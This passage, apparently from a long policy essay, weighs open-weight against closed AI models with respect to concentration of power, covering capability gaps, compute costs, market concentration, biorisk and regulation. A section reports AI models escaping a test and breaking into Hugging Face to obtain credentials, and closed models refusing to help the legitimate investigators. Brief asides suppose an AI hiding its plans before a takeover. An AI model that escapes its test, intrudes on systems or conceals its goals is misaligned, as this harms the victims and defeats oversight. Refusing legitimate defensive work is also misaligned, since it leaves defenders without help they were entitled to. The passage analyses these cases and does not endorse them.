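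| Measured by | When | What | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

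Averages also hide where the gap falls. In Mozilla's comparison K3 took first place at building websites and was level with OpenAI's best model at operating a computer through text commands, 88.3 to 88.8. At professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led it by 92 points on a rating scale like the one for chess players. A lead of that size means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63 percent of comparisons. For many buyers this is not worth the difference in price. For a law firm with a large case it might be. (Most of these scores come from the companies that sell the models.)

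Every row of the table compares open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test. The table omits models that labs use only internally, so the real gap between the public and the leading labs is larger than any of these figures by an unknown amount.

### What bond investors make of it

Prices and benchmarks show how open models affect the companies that sell AI. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the whole economy differently. The idea is that long-term interest rates reflect beliefs about the future, because people who expect to be much richer, or expect no future at all, have less reason to save and so demand a higher return for lending. If news about AI changes those beliefs, government bond yields should move.

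An earlier study found that yields fell around the release of leading models, almost all of them closed. Björkegren added open models, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around a typical open one. When he pooled all the releases, the effects cancelled out.

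He then checked whether something other than openness could explain the difference, since open models tend to be weaker and many come from China. Openness was the strongest predictor of the change in yields. Yields did not respond noticeably to a model's score or its distance from the frontier. Among open releases, they also did not respond noticeably to whether the developer was Chinese.

This fits the idea that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but it also fits several others. Investors may expect many firms to borrow money to build their own AI systems. If the earlier study's interpretation is right, open releases would make both extreme wealth and extinction more likely.

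The method has a serious weakness. It assumes that release dates are unrelated to everything else that moves bond markets, and its 47 windows of 31 trading days are packed into less than three years, so the average day falls into about two of them. Björkegren's regression separates the overlapping effects by assuming that they add up, and in some of his tests the rise around open releases is hard to tell apart from the general trend. The results come from few events and do not directly measure who will hold power. They are mildly interesting evidence that investors do not regard an open and a closed model as the same product at different prices.

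### One copy and a hundred thousand

Amodei accepts that open weights "do help some" but argues that they mostly shift power to the owners of compute, by which he means the frontier labs and perhaps the companies that make the hardware. Anyone can check this with arithmetic, using Kimi K3 as an example.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes (TB), and at 4 bits, 1.4 TB. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot trained the model to work at 4 bits and publishes it in that form. A few parts stay at higher precision, which brings the download to 1.56 TB.

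All of this has to fit into the fast memory of AI chips, known as accelerators. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, because it activates only 16 of its 896 specialised parts at a time. But those 16 change from token to token, so the whole model must stay in memory. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and servers usually hold eight of them, or 2.3 TB in total. The costs below assume a rough price of half a million dollars for such a server.

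| | At 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB |
| B300 accelerators needed to hold them | 5 | 10 |
| Whole eight-accelerator servers | 1 | 2 |
| Rough cost | $0.5 million | $1 million |

*Kimi K3*, a guide from the chip-rental company Vast.ai, confirms that one B300 server can run the model. That is the minimum, and it leaves about 0.7 TB of memory for keeping track of conversations, which fills up quickly when many people send long documents. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which would cost about $4 million.

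A small firm is more likely to rent. If an accelerator rents for $4 an hour, a server that runs one copy of K3 costs about $70,000 a quarter. At the same rent, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 143,000 servers, each running one copy. In the setup Moonshot recommends, the same money would pay for nearly 18,000 copies. Anthropic does not spend its whole budget this way, since it also has to train models. Publishing the weights lets both companies use the same model, but the number of copies each can run still depends on its budget.

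How much the number of copies matters depends on what they are used for. The law office needs one copy to summarise its letters, and 142,999 more would not improve the summaries. Amodei's objection has little force there, because the release gave the office a copy that nobody else can switch off, which it did not have before. The objection is much stronger where more AI workers produce more results, as in automated research, searching software for flaws, or monitoring a population. In those cases, a lab or state with a hundred thousand copies can do things that a firm with one cannot.

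Smaller models need much less hardware. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 GB at 8 bits each, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB each can run it. Each computer can read 1.2 TB from memory per second, and generating a token requires reading about 42 GB, so if the two machines take turns, they produce at most about 29 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person reading along but far too slow for a company with a thousand customers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home graphics card match the frontier of a year earlier or less. Individuals can therefore own AI about as capable as last year's best, while the owners of compute can run this year's best models for many users.

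Firms that cannot buy hardware can still benefit from a release by using shared hosts, but then they depend on those hosts. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that running these models relies on a small number of hosting providers and that even researchers get little funding for it, so open weights "often remain inert for most users". In Mozilla's survey of software developers, however, 79 percent use open models and 71 percent use closed ones, with half using both. Open models are 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. Developers most often complained about the cost of infrastructure (27 percent) and about security and compliance (26 percent), while only 17 percent found the models too weak.

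Amodei's account of who owns the compute also needs a correction, because Anthropic depends on other companies' data centres, from which it has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell compute both to the labs and to people who run open models. If customers leave Anthropic for K3 on a rented server, Anthropic loses power and a cloud company may gain it. A few very large firms would still dominate the market, but control of the machines would be separate from control of the model, since the cloud company does not decide what the model will refuse or when a new version replaces it.

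### Using a model and improving it

Anyone with a modest budget can adapt an open-weight model to Portuguese contracts or radiology reports by training a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. Thousands of people do this, and their results are better than the original for their purpose. Alexander's remark that people can use an open-weight model but cannot improve it is therefore too strong for small changes.

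Making a model that is better in general is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. If each accelerator in the eight-chip server does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, the server would need about 23 years to train K2.5, although it can run the larger K3 today. Epoch AI also estimates, in a figure it calls speculative, that training GPT-5 took more than ten times as many calculations, which would take the same server about 260 years. These figures leave out experiments, which cost OpenAI far more than its final training runs.

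Linux, the free operating system, comes with everything a programmer needs to build the next version, but most open-weight models do not. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable recent releases and found that none provided the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Later training steps, such as teaching a model to use tools, often rely on private data as well.

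This makes openness a weak remedy for the internal lead. A lab that uses its best model to build the next one gains an advantage that the public cannot get by downloading weights. Open-weight developers do keep up, perhaps partly through distillation. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, through a platform designed to avoid detection. Some researchers doubt such accusations, and Mowshowitz calls K3 only "somewhat distilled". If the accusation is true, K3's quality depends partly on the spending of the closed lab it competes with.

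### Who makes the open models

Openness would be a poor defence against concentration if one or two companies produced all the open models. Longpre and colleagues tested whether this is the case using Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted each user at most once a day per model. Many of their results include only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because old models get millions of automatic downloads from software that nobody is really using.

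The records fall into three periods. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads, and the concentration index began at roughly 3,000 for developers and 6,000 for countries. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out with open weights, and thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own versions. The share held by developers outside the top twenty rose from 20 percent to more than half. In the third period, Chinese companies took the lead. Chinese models received 17.1 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American models received 15.8 percent. Most of the rest went to models from individuals and international online groups.

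Based on these shares, the index for that last year is roughly 500, which indicates a very unconcentrated market. The ten largest publishers contribute about 460 points, and the many small ones can add at most another 100 or so. By comparison, the index for businesses' spending on all models is more than 4,000.

That figure makes open AI look more dispersed than it is. Many of the small publishers repackage models that a few large companies trained, so downloads are spread more widely than the expensive work of training. Two companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (with its Qwen models), accounted for more than four fifths of China's share. Money also goes to far fewer developers than downloads do. In Menlo's survey, Kimi received 61 percent of business spending on open models, which puts the index for that market above 3,700 even if every other developer's share is tiny.

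Usage in 2026 followed the same pattern. In August, DeepSeek became the first open-model developer to lead OpenRouter for a month by number of requests, after Google had been first for 51 weeks. Eight of the top ten models there by tokens handled had open weights, seven of them from Chinese companies. OpenRouter is not representative, since Longpre and colleagues found that its user base is limited and its figures are skewed towards models that customers cannot easily buy elsewhere. But BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) also describes Chinese start-ups as leading in open weights.

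Americans who fear concentrated power may not feel safer with an alternative that comes from a few companies under an authoritarian government. The danger differs from that of a closed Chinese service, since the Chinese state cannot switch off K3 on a server in Ohio, but it could still keep K4 private. Moonshot also moved from an almost free licence to one with a fee within a year, without needing an order from the state.

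In classic predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until its rivals give up, then raises prices. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, doubts that a lab could do this with open weights, because it is hard to see how it would recover the money. The old weights would remain free, but a model is out of date after a year, so a company that had driven out its competitors could charge for the next one.

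### Supply depends on a few decisions

Users cannot make a company publish its weights, so the supply of open models depends on decisions that a handful of firms can reverse. Meta has changed its policy more than once. In February 2023 it offered its Llama model only to approved researchers. The weights leaked within a week or so, and Meta at first tried to have them removed. In July it published Llama 2 for everyone, and by 2024 people had downloaded Llama models nearly 350 million times. In April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, higher than any open-weight model listed at the time.

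Meta returned to open weights in stages. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that runs on a single graphics card, and on 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. That larger model had by then been a closed product for six months, longer than the average gap between open and closed models. Seven companies offered it to developers on the first day. The licence lets many developers use it for free but has "limited commercial terms" for the rest. Meta also gave the model more safety training and judged the result acceptable under its own rules.

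Alibaba is known for its open models but sells Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, and OpenAI and Google publish smaller models and keep their best ones closed. A company that publishes its second-best model attracts developers without giving up its main product. The public benefits from these releases, but the gap between open and closed models depends partly on business decisions. If the developer of the best open model stops publishing, the gap can grow by months without any technical progress.

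### Who gains when the weights are free

Companies give away something expensive when it helps them sell something else. Two products are complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. AI models are complements to chips and cloud services, so the seller's best price for them is zero. Stout, who defends open weights, describes this as a familiar strategy. Linux is free, and the companies that build on it make the money, including Google with Android and much of the cloud industry.

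Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that Nvidia also benefits when many small actors train and run models, because none of them will be strong enough to develop its own chips. Google already makes its own. Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn money from hosting open models whoever made them, and they will keep at least 70 percent even if Moonshot gets the 30 percent it wants. Apple can sell desktop computers with large memory for running open models. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models, and in August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which takes requests for both open and closed models.

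Academics have a stake in open models too, as Artzi admits he does, because university research depends heavily on them. He also works for Google DeepMind and deliberately does not discuss Google.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West gave the most developed version of this criticism in *Nature* in 2024. They argue that openness alone does not make AI more democratic, because a few large companies still own the compute, data and development tools. Openness can even strengthen those companies. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit that most AI researchers use, and what outsiders build with it fits easily into Meta's own systems.

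An argument made from self-interest can still be right, and a law office gets the same benefit from a free model whatever the motive behind it. But knowing the motive helps predict when the support will end. A chip seller will favour open weights for as long as open weights help sell chips. Meta will publish its weights as long as doing so hurts its rivals more than it hurts Meta. No signatory of the July letter has an interest in spreading the compute itself.

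### Does the road end at the state?

Artzi also asks who will pay to train open models. Volunteers can write open-source software because it takes mostly their time, but training a model costs a great deal in hardware and energy. Moonshot's licence is one answer, and it works by restoring some of the control the company gave up when it published the weights.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, responded to K3 by arguing that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier. He added that a world in which they dominate probably ends in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a kind of public infrastructure. The argument is that if customers can soon get nearly the same model for almost nothing, a developer cannot earn back the cost of training, and investors stop paying for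 it. People will still want better models, and then only a government can afford to make them. Ball called this a "dystopian hellscape". In a passage quoted in BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*, he says he has never met an advocate of open weights who does not eventually concede that things end there.

If Ball is right, supporters of open weights are working towards the most concentrated outcome, a single supplier that also commands the police. His employer would benefit if people believed him. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says that he personally supports open models, but also that many people who shape the discussion have an incentive to play down what the best open models can do.

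Stout replies that making AI models a commodity is not communism. Private companies supply many goods that are free to copy, such as open-source software, and cheap models would shift profits to data, applications and services rather than eliminate them. He also argues that Ball's position contradicts itself. If frontier models stay far ahead and valuable, customers will keep paying for them and investment will continue, and if customers stop paying, the lead was not worth its price.

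The second half of this reply is better than the first. Linux is a weak comparison because of the cost Artzi points to. Nobody has to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips to write the next version of Linux. Ball could answer the charge of contradiction by saying that a better model may be worth a great deal to society while the firm that trains it earns too little to pay for it, because others copy it within months. Economists know this problem from medicines, where patents exist to solve it. So the dispute depends on whether a lead of four to seven months is long enough to earn back the cost of a training run.

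So far, power seems to be staying with the owners of compute. The frontier labs' share of business spending on AI kept rising while strong open models were available, and Stewart reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. But this could change quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies that were moving to cheaper Chinese models even before K3 came out, and warns that the leading American models could become expensive niche products.

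Another reply to Ball accepts a large role for the state but disputes that this is a nightmare. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that open models will not give the public real access without help from public institutions, including money to run the models. A version of this has already been tried in Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The state paid for the model but cannot withdraw it, and anyone with the hardware can run it, change it or train a competitor from the same materials. This is very different from a government running the country's only AI service, although a government could move from one to the other simply by no longer publishing what it trains.

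## Whether wide access produces a balance of power

Openness advocates expect that once enough people can run strong AI, nobody will be able to dominate everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg gives the most explicit account of why this should happen in the essay that Meta published in August 2026. He never numbers the steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone gets the same AI capability.
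2. People and institutions with opposed interests use it to check one another.
3. Defenders keep up with attackers, because governments and large companies can run the same models on more compute.
4. The safe course is therefore to distribute AI as widely as possible, and the dangerous one is to leave it with a few.

In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralisation worries him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

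He supports the argument with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. Likewise, if only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, it would strengthen systems everywhere.

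Both examples compare a single owner with universal ownership and leave out the cases in between, such as a few companies having the best AI while everyone else has older models. That case is closer to the present, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Zuckerberg himself calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" when he argues against slowing down American labs. If he is right, people with a free model that is four months old do not have the same capability as the labs.

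Some critics reject the whole argument because they doubt that anyone can control such systems, however many people own one. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, makes this objection in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). But the argument has problems even if AI does exactly what its users ask.

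### Who has more compute

When Meta released its largest Llama model in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that governments and institutions with more compute could check bad actors who had less, as long as everyone had similar generations of models, according to Time.

This fits badly with the example of the lawyers. Citizens are supposed to be safe from one another because they are equally strong, and from criminals because the police are much stronger than criminals. But the police could use their extra compute just as effectively against anyone else. A government that can run a thousand times as many copies of a model as a criminal gang can probably also run a thousand times as many as a trade union or an opposition party.

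Defenders do not always have more compute than attackers. A well-funded criminal group could rent more chips than the police of a poor country can afford. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Time that AI-powered attacks are much more dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources. He also said that not all large actors are benevolent, and that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power.

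In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, the law professor Goodman (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and objects that Zuckerberg would let technology companies decide who gets to use it. Meta plans to offer free AI to billions of people and to auction extra compute. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the software consultant Daly replies that an auction gives compute to whoever can pay the most. A free assistant that plans recipes and enough compute to discover a drug both count as "access", but they give their users very different amounts of power.

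Zuckerberg recognises the problem when he discusses AI that improves itself. Such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. A lab with 2 percent of the world's compute would then have about twice the effective compute of everyone else combined (2 × 100 = 200, against 98). He proposes that Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies build enough compute to stay competitive at self-improvement while still devoting most of it to individuals' goals. This might balance power among a handful of companies, but the public would still be their customers.

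### Courts have a judge

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord who owns ten thousand flats, and both use the same AI lawyer. The landlord can pay for a thousand copies to file motions, demand documents and appeal every ruling, and the tenant's one copy has to respond to every filing. Daly calls this "automated attrition" and thinks that giving both sides an AI lawyer would make the lawsuit more expensive without changing who wins.

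I think Daly is too pessimistic about this example. A judge can limit the number of filings, dismiss frivolous motions and order the landlord to pay the tenant's costs. Extra copies also stop helping at some point, because once a good lawyer has found the relevant law and facts, a thousand more will not make a weak case strong. And a tenant who has no lawyer today would gain a lot from having one.

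But the tenant benefits because the court has rules, an impartial judge, and officers to enforce the ruling. Zuckerberg takes democratic institutions as his model, but Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* argues that people designed those checks and balances, which depend on constitutions, due process and enforceable rights. Without such institutions, rivalry can also lead to collusion or an arms race.

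Many contests have no judge, or only a weak one. A competition authority may take years to deal with a firm that is crushing its rivals, and two armies usually have no authority above them. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, compares AI to the dragons of a television series. When one family has all the dragons, it imposes a brutal peace. When the family splits and both sides have dragons, the result is civil war. A story proves nothing, but this one illustrates how a second owner of a weapon can start a fight as well as deter one.

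Even a good court depends on people to enforce its decisions. If a ruler has replaced the police with obedient AI, the ruler can seize a citizen's house even after the citizen's excellent lawyer has won the case.

### Patching software

Software is the best case for the claim that defence keeps up with attack. A programmer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user at almost no cost. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it.

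Equal access matters a lot to the balance between attackers and defenders. If a program has 20 flaws that the best available model can find, and the defender's weaker model finds each with 90 percent probability, the defender's chance of catching all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. An attacker with the best model will then probably find a way in. At 99 percent per flaw, the defender's chance rises to 82 percent. If both sides run the same model and the defender runs it for longer, the attacker will mostly rediscover flaws that the defender has already fixed.

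This is a strong argument against reserving the best hacking models for a few approved organisations. antirez, who created the database software Redis, complains that volunteers who maintain free software miss bugs they could have found, because they are not in the labs' special access programmes. Meanwhile people with the right interests can get frontier models, or retrain open ones for hacking. The letter that Microsoft coordinated also argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'.

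In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sees "at least some hope" that defence can keep up with AI-led cyberattacks if people invest in it. But he says that if one country has the most powerful AI, others will not be able to defend themselves, even if neither attack nor defence has a natural advantage.

Fixes also take time, and they don't protect a hospital that never installs them on its ten-year-old machines. As Daly notes, attackers choose the time and target, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. Both sides start finding new flaws on the day a stronger model comes out, but an attacker can use one immediately, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. Zuckerberg accepts this to some extent, since he wants the government to see new models early and have "potentially some period of advantage in using advanced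 systems". That is sensible, but it means he too wants some people to have the best AI before everyone else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Some of this was tried in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could hack, and had turned off safeguards that normally limit such behaviour. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

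Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but did not tamper with the public models. The company's own AI tools helped it notice the break-in. The closed models, which Forlini reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused to help investigate because the work involved submitting large amounts of real attack data, and their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. With GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, Hugging Face finished in hours what would usually take days. Because it ran the model on its own machines, it also did not have to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

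Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. It concluded that safety must keep pace with capabilities, gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders and encouraged others to apply. In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

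Others used the incident to support arguments they were already making. Zuckerberg wrote that Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities", although Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company with only the models that refused to help it. antirez thinks the first serious AI accident will probably also happen inside a frontier lab, and that a leaked closed model is more dangerous than an openly released one, because people have usually tested the open model before its release. Newton, by contrast, could not see how anyone would read about such hacks and conclude that more people should get these models immediately. Representative Ted Lieu said the incident showed the need for a bill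 requiring companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models, which they cannot do once they have published the weights.

The incident does show that a safeguard can lock out a legitimate defender during an attack, and that an open-weight model can solve this problem. Because the attack came from a closed lab, the incident also supports the claim in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

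But the Hugging Face incident gives little evidence about whether defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has the weights. The attackers were not people with an open model, and they were not trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee noted that the AI sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems as a simulation that changed nothing. Hugging Face also had its own chips and a skilled security team, which most victims lack.

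Developers could also avoid locking out defenders by vetting them in advance, as OpenAI does. But developers would then decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of gatekeeping that openness advocates object to. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines, though it said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Why biology may be different

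Protecting people from a new virus is slower than patching software. Amodei's July reply for Anthropic cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use, as an example of how even a fast defence takes years. A virus spreads by itself, but defenders have to detect it and organise treatment and vaccination for huge numbers of people. AI could speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade others to take it.

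In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains that biological attacks have been rare because until now they have required great skill, and the people with that skill usually have careers, stable lives and little wish to kill strangers. People who do want to kill many strangers usually lack the skill or discipline. A model that can guide them through every step would make up for what they lack. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

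Zuckerberg's checks fail here because they work through response and deterrence. If a rival sues me, my lawyer answers, but my owning a model does nothing to stop a stranger from releasing a virus, and the threat of punishment means little to someone who expects to die. The number of people with access also matters. If ten million people could carry out an attack and only one in ten million tried each year, the world should expect about one attempt a year. (The numbers are invented, but this is why Amodei says that the motive only has to appear once.)

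Zuckerberg replies that this risk calls for humility because there are few precedents. He says bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control the physical production of dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful examples emerged.

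The physical controls are a good idea, and Amodei also supports them. He wants the law to require companies that make genetic material to screen orders, because many do not do this reliably. The historical argument is weaker. If attacks were rare because they were difficult, we can infer little from their rarity about a world in which AI makes them easier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed because it lacked the expertise.

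Amodei concedes that even people who could carry out an attack may not want to, which is the best objection to his own view. Disturbed people may lack the patience for months of work, and a disease might kill them too. He calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on". It is still a reason to think that the danger will grow more slowly than the models' abilities. antirez adds that open models are not yet dangerous in this way.

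### Waiting for the first disaster

Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that if AI capabilities changed significantly, it might no longer be safe to make them open source (Fortune, 2025). He now proposes to watch for harm and react. Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how this would work for a harm we cannot recover from, such as an engineered pandemic.

Scott Alexander defends waiting for a different reason, arguing in Astral Codex Ten that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, often too strongly, once one has begun. Safety advocates have limited political influence, so they should use it to prevent a danger in advance only if the first warning would come too late. In his view, an AI takeover meets that condition because a clever AI would hide its plans until it was ready. Criminal hacking doesn't meet it because, although hacking might cause billions of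 dollars in damage, the government would act long before the internet collapsed.

He applies the same reasoning to biology. Most bioterrorists are very ineffective, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and an attack that would have killed one person will kill two. The government will then panic and ban open-weight models.

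Alexander acknowledges the main weakness of his argument. Bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that perhaps nobody would attempt an attack between the point where AI makes attacks twice as effective and the point where it makes them a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings. If AI's contribution doubled every six months, the increase would take four and a half years, and somebody would probably try something in that time. If it doubled every month, the increase would take nine months, and the first warning could be the catastrophe itself. Alexander thinks that better tools would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking would alarm people first.

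A ban would also stop only new releases, so his plan works only if no model published before the first attack can help with a much worse one. This is more plausible if open models keep trailing closed ones, because governments can then learn what open models will be able to do before anyone publishes the weights. Alexander relies on a lag of about six months when he discusses the danger of open models turning on people. The lag also helps with misuse, provided that somebody tests the closed models for it and acts on the results.

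Alexander and Zuckerberg support the same policy but expect different outcomes. Zuckerberg thinks the harm may never come, and that more science is the long-term answer to it. Alexander would be shocked if open weights did not lead to at least a small disaster.

### How dispersal could end in concentration

Many safety advocates worry that a disaster caused by widely available AI would make governments much more powerful. They argue that if small groups could kill thousands of people with a model anyone can download, the public would demand protection, and only a state that could monitor laboratories, computers and perhaps homes could provide it. Whoever controlled that surveillance would have more power over ordinary people than any AI company has now.

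Two years after his paper on openness, Bostrom considered an extreme case of wide access in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the knowledge would fail, because students would rediscover it. After some cities were destroyed, he expects people would accept harsh punishments, informants and constant surveillance, and might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people to stop one real plotter. The hypothesis is that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing crime and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

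Bostrom describes a surveillance system in which everyone wears a recording device, and AI checks the recordings and passes suspicious ones to human officers. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everybody on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom does not recommend building it. He calls the hypothesis an open question and warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative.

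Amodei warns that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions, and that an overreaction to it could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". He fears that large groups will seize power and that small ones will cause mass destruction. Seizing power means becoming stronger than everyone else, so that danger comes from whoever is already strongest. Destruction only needs to be easier to cause than to prevent, so it can come from almost anybody. Publishing weights somewhat weakens the strongest and strengthens almost anybody, so it can reduce the risk of a seizure of power while increasing the risk of mass destruction.

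This does not have to happen. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* raises the objection that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and without an attack there may be no panic. Closed models can also cause a scare, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, which prompted a call for new powers to shut down AI. A government could even use the fear of terrorism as an excuse to restrict open models and keep the best AI for itself, which would concentrate power without any attack.

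A frightened public might also accept much narrower measures than universal surveillance. Bostrom mentions background checks for workers in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. These measures give the state more power over only a small number of people and businesses.

Such measures take time to set up, though, and Bostrom doubts that governments can wait until the danger is obvious. International agreements can take decades, and someone might attack very soon after the threat becomes clear. This is his strongest reply to Alexander, who thinks that pushing for restrictions early would use up all of safety advocates' goodwill and still fail. If Bostrom is right, people who fear a powerful state have a reason to accept some limited rules before an attack, because the rules a government writes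 in the weeks afterwards will probably be much worse.

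## How rules on frontier labs and compute are meant to limit power

Governments have already written some limited rules of this kind, and most follow the same plan. Developers above a set threshold, which only the few largest meet, must explain how they handle dangers, test their models, report accidents and let employees speak up. Outsiders then know enough to object, sue or demand stricter laws, and in some versions a regulator can stop a release. The developer keeps its model but has to use it under outside scrutiny.

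### Who has to comply

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If an accelerator does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, that takes about 3,200 accelerators running for a year, or 12,700 for three months. At $4 per accelerator-hour, the run would cost about $110 million. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by calling the last part of training fine-tuning.

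Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning developers above the compute threshold whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares start-ups, but it would also exempt a lab that had no revenue and kept its model to itself from filing the law's reports on internal use, however capable the model.

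The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. A general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which would cost about $11 million at the same rental price. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission can also add models below the threshold. The duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue, but largely to models offered on the EU market.

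Even the lower threshold misses strong models. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K3, is 58 percent of the European threshold and 6 percent of the Californian one. Compute measures the resources a developer used, and followers can use much less than leaders. California's legislators partly anticipated this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

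### What they have to do

Both laws require the largest developers to look for serious dangers and report them, but they differ in who sees the results and what happens to a company that disobeys.

| | SB 53 (large frontier developers) | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
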